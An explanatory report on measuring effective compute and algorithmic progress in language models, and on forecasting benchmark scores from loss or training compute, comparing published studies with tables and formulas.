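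| Constants | Predicted loss (nats) | Compute-optimal run with equal loss | Compute of that run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, rounded as published | 1.949 | 26 billion parameters, 2.3 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 1.944 | 29 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Besiroglu | 2.022 | 34 billion parameters, 0.64 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The equal-loss figure is therefore between 18 and 50 per cent of the compute used. The difference between 2.9 and 3.6 comes entirely from rounding the Hoffmann constants. All three estimates are also long extrapolations, since 15 trillion tokens is more than ten times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

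Under the Besiroglu constants, the model's small size accounts for 0.173 nats of its loss above the floor, and limited training data accounts for 0.032. More data can reduce only the 0.032. On the equal-loss reading, the effective compute of an 8-billion-parameter model using the baseline recipe therefore could not exceed about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, even with unlimited data. On the recipe reading, its effective compute would keep rising for as long as training continued.

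The choice of reading can change which of two models has more effective compute. The 8-billion-parameter model has 3.6 times as much effective compute as a compute-optimal baseline run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP on the recipe reading, but about a third less than the baseline on the equal-loss reading with the Besiroglu constants.

The equal-loss reading matches the definition of effective compute as the compute a baseline would need to perform equally well, and it is better for comparing finished models by their loss. The recipe reading is more useful for judging training methods, because choosing a small model doesn't lower the multiplier. That choice may be sensible even though it increases training compute, because the 34-billion-parameter model in the table would need about four times as much compute as the smaller one for every token it processed in use.

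Reflection AI avoids this problem when it tests changes, because every model on its ladder has the same number of training tokens per active parameter, so its multipliers compare equally overtrained models. Multiplying Beam's total compute by one of these multipliers would give effective compute under the recipe reading. Calculating the equal-loss figure would require a separate baseline ladder of compute-optimal models, measured on the same validation text.

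## Estimating algorithmic progress from outside the labs

A lab can measure a compute multiplier by training its own baseline models. Outsiders usually have only what developers publish, such as a model's size, the amount of training data, the release date and some test results. They use this information to estimate algorithmic progress, the rate at which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. They can then estimate a model's effective compute by multiplying its training compute by the progress since some reference year.

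### Matching a fixed image classifier

The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and measure how little computation newer designs need to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of the photographs in the ImageNet test. Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, took later designs, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations needed to train each one to that accuracy.

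GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet needed 25 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. EfficientNet needed less because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. From AlexNet to EfficientNet, the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

Small training choices affected the measured gain. Smoothing the learning rate schedule often raised a newer model's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, although it barely changed the final accuracy. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes instead of 90, its accuracy would have been only 0.3 points lower, but the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. The gain also varied by task, and in machine translation it was 61-fold in three years.

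Hernandez and Brown also estimated growth in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest AI training runs by the 25-fold efficiency gain on the AlexNet task, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase. Effective compute here means the compute that 2012 models would have needed to reach 2018 abilities with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. They called the estimate speculative because it applies a gain measured on a small image classifier to the largest runs of the time. They also thought 25 was probably too low, because the method doesn't count the progress that first made AlexNet's accuracy possible.

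### A scaling law that includes the date

Scaling up old language models until they matched modern ones would cost far too much. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted a statistical model to published results. They started from the Hoffmann formula and replaced model size and data with "effective" versions that grow with the calendar year Y:

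$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)} \qquad L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which parameter and data efficiency improve. The preferred version omits the irreducible loss term because the data were insufficient to estimate it. Since compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

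The data covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with losses on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-established test sets. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold reduction each year (1.8 to 6.3). Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their statistical model, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6.

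The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the evidence, still put algorithmic progress at 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. The uncertainty now looks larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, a lead author of that study, reports an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year using updated data.

Extending the trend over the period from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warned against taking this figure literally, because no gain in their dataset reached even 10,000-fold. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data, since either one lets a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

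### When better labs make different choices

The formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the estimate can be wrong when they don't. If the labs with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to the data and underestimates progress. If good methods instead let a lab use less data, the fit overestimates progress. In simulations that used the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, a true rate of 45 per cent a year was estimated as 16.5 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second.

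Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. They estimated the data exponent β at 0.04, but controlled experiments give a value of about 0.37. Calculating the rate involves dividing by β, so the true rate could be about nine times lower, with a halving time of more than six years instead of 8.4 months.

Whitfill offers this only as a first-pass argument. The ninefold figure is probably too high because the 2024 fit, like Kaplan's formulas, had no floor, which makes its exponent smaller than the experimental one. Comparing the 2024 exponent with Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095 instead would reduce the factor from nine to about 2.4, although Kaplan's team used different text.

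### Testing the innovations directly

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions could together account for a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency. They changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each main operation instead of after it | 1.87× |
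| AdamW instead of a simpler optimizer, SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning rate schedule | under 1.05× |

These gains are far too small. At this scale, the whole change from LSTMs to the modern transformer yielded a gain of only 7.9×. Adding other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better datasets and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76×.

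Most of the missing gain may come from changes that help more at larger scales. In fits to small models, the transformer's loss above the floor fell as C^−0.093 and the LSTM's as C^−0.067, so the gap widens as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule gave a 352× gain, and switching to Hoffmann's split between model size and data gave another 3.7×. The second gain also depends on scale, because Kaplan's rule oversizes models more as compute grows. Their formula puts that gain at only about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP. Everything else contributed 2.6×, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models that they took from other papers.

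The total is about 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes account for 1,309× of it, or 88 per cent in logarithms, the natural way to divide gains that multiply. That share is of the progress this reconstruction explains, which excludes better data, better tokenizers and post-training. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes an earlier version of the reconstruction, which gave 91 per cent for a larger compute budget, 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the real shortfall may be larger, since the 3,360 covers 2012 to 2023 and the 22,000 only 2014 to 2023.

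The evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs is fairly good, but the figure of 352 is much less certain because it depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and used about 10^17 FLOP, so the curve has to hold for another five orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two exponents is wrong by a quarter in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent much less effort learning to scale LSTMs than transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

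### What scale does to a yearly rate

If gains depend on scale, no single yearly rate applies to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows at the historical rate of 4.1 times a year. Their multiplier grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when the same models are measured against ordinary transformers.

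The rate also depends on the developer's compute budget. At 10^16 FLOP, which is within reach of almost any research group, the gain over a decade may have been only about 20×, less than the gain from better hardware. The yearly rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes a field whose budgets were growing rapidly, so it could be far too high for a lab whose compute stayed fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model of this, in which better algorithms help only while training compute keeps pace with them. In that model, a lab that stopped adding compute would eventually stop improving, however many new algorithms it found.

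But scale can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily.

### Better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of what researchers count as algorithmic progress comes from better training data, though changes to architectures and optimizers had begun to matter more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining openly published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained models on each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the datasets differed, they compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss.

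Over six years, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the two separate factors would give 44, so either the gains overlap or the benchmark scores are too noisy to combine this way.

The rate of 1.57 is low partly because the models were small and the test left out synthetic data. The large share attributed to data may also not hold at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful filtering, while a large model can make use of more mediocre text and would have to repeat a heavily filtered dataset many times.

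### One scale from many benchmarks

Few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Old models fail the new ones and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, get around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

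In this formula, C_m is the capability of model m, not compute, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 12 per cent and GPT-5 (capability 2.65) would score 90 per cent.

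Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. The researchers fitted all the values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so they could bring these in afterwards to estimate progress:

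$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

F_m is training compute and b_m is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. Within a family of models that share a recipe, b_m should be constant, so the slope of capability against the log of compute gives k. The average k across three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b_m rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year of that improvement with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

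| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly reduction in compute | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The estimate is sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. A model family that gains less from extra compute makes everyone else's progress look faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but have no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that k is the same for every recipe, which rules out the kind of scale dependence that Gundlach's team found.

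### Why benchmarks suggest faster progress

The sixfold rate is about twice the loss-based rate, but their intervals overlap so much that the difference may not be real.

Training data can improve benchmark scores much more than it improves general prediction. A dataset of worked exam questions could raise a model's exam results while hardly changing its loss on Wikipedia. Developers also know which benchmarks customers look at, and some gains from targeting them won't carry over to other work. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical, because models generalize to some extent.

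Post-training is another cause, because the 2024 study excluded it, while benchmark scores usually come from finished models. Developers rarely disclose how much compute their post-training used. The estimates also cover different periods. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the most capable models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, but the method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated datasets that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but one of its four measures showed no change.

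Another outside method shows less change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that models reach at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limit fitted to older models still described newer ones well, but in mathematics it kept rising. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year on all tasks, the other limits should have risen too, unless extra compute hardly affects those scores.

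The highest estimates come from fitting a line, for each capability level, through the models that reached it with the least training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, got 60× from a weighted average of such lines. The median was 16×, and the author's best guess was 20×. When a line has few models, its slope can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 240-million-fold gain if that rate continued for a year. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can distil a larger model whose compute isn't counted.

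| Source | What stays fixed | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image-recognition accuracy | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on two text collections | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, relative to an LSTM | 2.1× | not given |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1–50× |
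| MIRI | Combined benchmark index | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI | Overall judgement, with post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges are not all of the same kind. Patel and Han's covers only the noise in their own experiment. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with halving times of 6 to 8 months, but one is the 2024 loss study, one is a guess by Amodei, and one is based on falling prices for open models.

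Over three years, an annual rate of 1.57 multiplies effective compute by about 4, a rate of 3 by 27, and a rate of 10 by 1,000. The choice of rate can greatly affect forecasts of AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with no additional chips or human researchers. This happened in 49 per cent of the simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

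## Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Researchers usually forecast a benchmark score in two steps, because even an accurate loss forecast doesn't show how many exam questions a model will get right or how many working programs it will write. They predict the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers from its training compute, then convert that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve. These forecasts have come within a point of the real score on some tests and missed by more than ten points on others.

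### Soft and hard metrics

A hard metric counts each answer as right or wrong. Examples are accuracy on a multiple-choice exam and the share of programming problems a model solves on its first attempt. A soft metric uses the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

Soft metrics, such as loss on the correct answer, can improve while hard metrics, such as accuracy, stay flat. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2 per cent and a wrong option 30 per cent. A somewhat larger model gives the correct option 10 per cent and the wrong one still 30. Both models choose the wrong answer, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on the correct answer falls from 5.6 bits to 3.3. Marin saw this pattern in its Delphi models. Below about 10^21 FLOP, their scores stayed near chance while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly.

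A soft metric also ignores the wrong options if it measures only the probability of the correct answer. A model can give the correct answer more probability while giving a plausible wrong answer even more, so two models with the same loss on the correct answers can have different accuracies. The S-shaped curve describes only the typical relationship between this loss and accuracy.

### A worked example

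All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab plans to test a model on a four-option exam, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Its small models suggest that the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte, follows

$$L(C) = 0.30 + 0.50\left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{-0.10}$$

and other models suggest that accuracy depends on this loss as

$$\text{Acc}(L) = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{25(L - 0.55)}}$$

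At a loss of 0.55, a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The 25 in the exponent sets how steep the curve is. The last two columns show what happens if the forecast loss is 2 per cent too high.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy | Accuracy with loss 2 per cent too high | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.800 | 25.1% | 25.1% | under 0.1 |
| 10^21 | 0.697 | 26.8% | 26.3% | 0.5 |
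| 10^22 | 0.615 | 37.2% | 34.4% | 2.8 |
| 10^23 | 0.551 | 62.2% | 57.1% | 5.1 |
| 10^24 | 0.499 | 83.6% | 80.2% | 3.4 |

The same percentage error in loss does almost no harm at the bottom of the curve and costs 5 points in the middle. For a small error ΔL,

$$\Delta\text{Acc} \approx -25 \times 0.75 \times s(1-s)\,\Delta L$$

where s is the share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score that the model has covered. The product s(1−s) is largest when s is one half, and there an error of 0.01 bits per byte changes the predicted accuracy by 4.7 points. Labs often want forecasts for exactly this part of the curve, because a benchmark is most informative when models score somewhere between guessing and perfection.

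The curve can also be wrong. Suppose the lab has trained nothing larger than 10^21 FLOP and has no other models to draw on. Its scores have risen by less than 2 points, which is hard to tell from noise on a 1,000-question exam. A curve with a midpoint of 0.50 and a steepness of 18.7 would match its scores at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP to within 0.2 points. But at 10^23 FLOP it would predict 46 per cent instead of 62, even if the loss forecast were perfect. To choose between the two curves, the lab needs scores from models that perform well above chance.

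### Llama 3 and the average over many tasks

In 2024, Meta forecast the benchmark score of its largest Llama 3 model. It used small, compute-optimal training runs to predict the model's loss on correct answers. To fit the S-shaped curve relating that loss to the score, it added its older Llama 2 models, which scored well above the small ones. The forecast was slightly too low. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, point out that Meta predicted only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A single close forecast is weak evidence that the method works in general.

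Gadre and colleagues (2024) forecast an average over many tasks instead. They trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets, and related the average error rate to perplexity on ordinary text:

$$\text{Err} = \epsilon - k\,P^{-\gamma}$$

Here P is perplexity and ε is the error rate that very weak models approach. As perplexity falls, the term subtracted from ε grows, so the error rate drops. Averaging across tasks helps because some may improve earlier than expected and others later, and these differences partly cancel.

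An average score across tasks is useful for comparing two general-purpose recipes, but it can hide performance on the one ability a lab cares about. Forecasts of an average can also be imprecise. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted an S-shaped curve to aggregate scores on two collections of tasks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Predictions for models with ten times more compute had an average error of 6 points.

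### Eight tasks for 1 per cent of the compute

Bhagia and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, tried to predict scores on individual tasks using a ladder of small models that took much less compute to train. The ladder had 16 models, at four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute for the two models whose scores they wanted to predict. Those were OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens.

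For each task, they fitted the Hoffmann formula to the loss on correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 measurements of loss and accuracy from throughout the 16 runs, excluding the noisy first tenth of each. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, because the fit could otherwise fail on tasks where every small model did badly.

| Task | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
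|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The forecasts for the top four tasks were off by at most 2.1 points, while those for the other four were off by 6.9 points on average. The worst forecast was for ARC-Challenge, the task that Meta had predicted well, and it was 10 to 11 points too low.

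Perfect loss forecasts would have removed less than half of the error in the predicted scores. When Bhagia and colleagues used forecast losses, the average error was 5.9 per cent of the actual score for the 7B model and 6.1 per cent for the 13B model. When they put the models' true losses into the same curves, the errors fell to 3.7 and 3.5 per cent. For the 7B model on ARC-Challenge, the prediction would have been about 5 points too low even with the true loss, and the error in the loss forecast lowered it by nearly 6 more.

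Errors can also cancel, which makes a good result less reassuring. On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, predicting the 7B model's score from its true loss would have given a number almost 3 points too high. But the forecast loss was too high, which lowered the final prediction to only 1.2 points below the actual score. Another model could easily have two errors in the same direction.

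The ladder's largest run used about an eightieth of the 7B model's compute and a two-hundredth of the 13B model's. It also stopped at 200 tokens per parameter, while the 7B and 13B models had about 570 and 380 respectively. Extrapolating this far may help explain why the loss forecasts missed by 5 to 7 per cent on average, far more than Marin's 0.2 per cent on general text.

Bhagia and colleagues made the problem easier in two ways. They left out two tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because scores on them did not improve steadily across the ladder. They also scored each question by choosing the option whose text had the lowest loss. The harder format shows the model all the options and requires it to pick a letter, a skill that models typically lack until they have several billion parameters. A forecast of 48.4 per cent on MMLU in the easier format therefore does little to predict the score in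 the harder one.

The four tasks with large errors tended to be those whose scores fluctuated most between neighbouring checkpoints of the same run. To help identify which predictions to distrust, a lab can measure these fluctuations before it relies on a forecast.

### Delphi's borrowed curve

Marin used the two-step method to forecast three benchmarks for its Delphi models: MMLU, HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The soft metric is the log probability of the answer options for MMLU, and bits per byte for the other two, where the model has to write out its answer.

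Delphi's smaller models scored too close to chance to show where accuracy would start to rise. Marin could still use them to find the trend in the soft metric, but it took the S-shaped curve from other models. Its evaluation suite included open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families and an earlier 8-billion-parameter Marin model. The curve works for Delphi only if a given loss on the answers corresponds to roughly the same accuracy in all these families, despite their different training data.

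Marin's model card doesn't report forecast errors for MMLU, HumanEval or GSM8K. The small error in the forecast of Delphi's overall loss doesn't measure the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts, because each benchmark needs its own loss forecast and its own curve.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, which proposes a different way to forecast hard benchmarks, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) separately tested the two-step method on GSM8K, using ten Delphi models, one for each compute budget. The largest model scores about 26 per cent. When they fitted both steps to the smaller models alone, the predicted accuracy stayed near zero because the S-shaped curve had only near-zero scores to fit. The errors were between 16 and 24 points.

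Adding eleven outside models gave a well-fitted curve. But when van Adrichem and colleagues held out enough of the larger Delphi models, the loss forecast became inaccurate and the accuracy forecast was poor again. The model at 10^23 FLOP is close to the steepest part of the curve, so a small error in predicted bits per byte caused a large error in predicted accuracy.

These errors come from the replication, and Marin's own forecast may have been more accurate. The two teams used different subsets of the problems and different prompts, and their loss measurements for the same models differed by 0.84 per cent on average and 2.09 per cent at most. In the hypothetical example above, a 2 per cent error in loss near the middle of the curve shifts the predicted score by 5 points. To forecast accurately, a lab therefore has to measure loss the same way for the small models, the outside models and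 the final one.

Borrowing a curve also requires outside models that are better than the one a lab plans to train. Marin could find many, because Delphi is a research project well behind the frontier. A company training the world's most capable model can only fit the curve to weaker models, including its own earlier ones, so it has to extrapolate both the curve and the loss.

### From compute straight to accuracy

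A lab can also leave out the loss and fit benchmark scores directly to compute, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's coding results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that this works better than two steps. The researchers, who work at Apple, proposed the law

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

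where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

This law has only two constants, but it produces an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.2 and accuracy is 37 per cent at 10^21 FLOP, then accuracy at each power of ten from 10^18 to 10^23 is about 2, 8, 20, 37, 53 and 67 per cent. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute grows at first and later shrinks.

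For multiple-choice tests, the law needs an adjustment for guessing:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

On a test where guessing scores 25 per cent, a raw score of 40 per cent becomes 20 per cent, because 40 is a fifth of the way from 25 to 100. Krajewski and colleagues estimated the guessing score from ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOP.

Their full set of 130 training runs included models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. They also tried a more flexible curve that can bend once. Its average error was slightly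 higher, at 2.5 points, but each curve was more accurate on six benchmarks.

They then compared the direct methods with two versions of the two-step method, again predicting the runs above 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Method | Average error (points) | Average error relative to the actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, two constants | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct, with one bend | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-step, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
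| Two-step, S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

(The direct law's average here is 1.5 points rather than 2.0, so this comparison may cover a different set of results.)

Krajewski and colleagues think the two-step forecasts did worse because errors in the predicted loss grow when the second step converts that loss into accuracy. Bhagia's ARC-Challenge result is a clear example. But the two-step curves also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so some of the gap may come from the particular formulas and fitting procedure. The S-shaped version had a typical error of 1.7 points on those models, compared with 1.1 for the direct law.

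The comparison also left out a major advantage of the two-step method, which is that part of the curve can come from more capable models. Meta and Marin used such models, whereas Krajewski's team fitted every curve to its own smaller runs. Bhagia and colleagues got the opposite result on some tasks. A single step helped on a few, but the two-step method was better on MMLU, which Krajewski's team did not test, and on HellaSwag, which it did. The two teams also extrapolated over very different distances, 6.7 times the compute in one case and roughly 80 to 200 times in the other, so we can't tell from their error figures which method is better.

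### When the direct law holds

The simple law assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues adapted the Hoffmann formula, leaving out its floor:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The predictions were tested on runs that either used more than 6 × 10^21 FLOP or had 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the experiments. The average error was 1.8 points.

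The law has no term for a ceiling below 100 per cent, so it predicts that every score would approach 100 per cent with enough compute. But benchmarks contain ambiguous questions and errors in their answer keys. These flaws hardly matter when the best models score 50 per cent, but they make forecasts too optimistic when scores are close to the ceiling. The researchers give a version of the law with a lower ceiling for such cases.

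Changing the training data changes the law's constants, sometimes drastically. Krajewski's main mixture was 75 per cent web text, 15 per cent code and 10 per cent worked mathematics. When the team trained 44 more models on C4, a dataset of web pages, the law still fitted eight general benchmarks, but the models did no better than chance at code and mathematics. The errors that Krajewski and colleagues report for GSM8K imply that their largest models averaged roughly 58 per cent. The Delphi model that scored 26 per cent used more than twice as much compute. Prompts and other details may account for some of this difference, but a law fitted to one project's models would not predict the other's scores.

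The most restrictive condition is that the small models must do better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues left out any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such scores were too noisy to fit. On GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2 per cent, so this rule would exclude all of them. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve directly to Delphi's scores at up to 10^22 FLOP, but their forecast for the largest model was still 12 points too low.

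The evidence also comes from one kind of model at one stage of training. Krajewski's team did not test mixture-of-experts models, which many labs now use, or models after fine-tuning.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compared three ways to predict scores on tasks where models write out a solution. The three laws were based on compute, on parameters and tokens, and on the probability that a model gives to reference solutions. All three predicted about equally well. But the constants in the law based on reference solutions were stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, while those in the other two were stable only over the last 1.5 to 2.5. This suggests that a lab could start fitting the law based on reference solutions with much smaller models.

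*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The paper argues that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information, and that no simple formula fits every task. The network can learn curves that aren't S-shaped, but it must be trained on data from past runs, and a lab can't check its forecast by inspecting two or three constants.

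## Checking where loss fails to predict capability

A lab can forecast a model's loss correctly and still mispredict its capabilities. The lab's small models may score too close to zero to show a trend, or performance on the task may not improve steadily as loss falls. Two models with the same loss can also differ in ability, especially if they were trained on different data or fine-tuned. A lab can test for most of these problems before it relies on a forecast.

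### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict such an ability. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. But more scale was enough, since Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

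Sudden jumps in capability may come from the way researchers score the tests, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a correct answer has five tokens and the test gives no partial credit. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, the score rises from 1 per cent to 8, 33 and 77 per cent. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden jump on the test, but a metric that gives partial credit would show it as gradual.

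Wei's team had already found that on six emergent tasks, the loss on the answers improved even in small models that scored close to random. They did not think the lack of partial credit could fully explain the jumps in scores, because scores also jumped on classification tasks. Schaeffer's argument can apply to many of those tasks too, since accuracy is also a hard metric. But neither argument gives the scale at which a score will start to rise.

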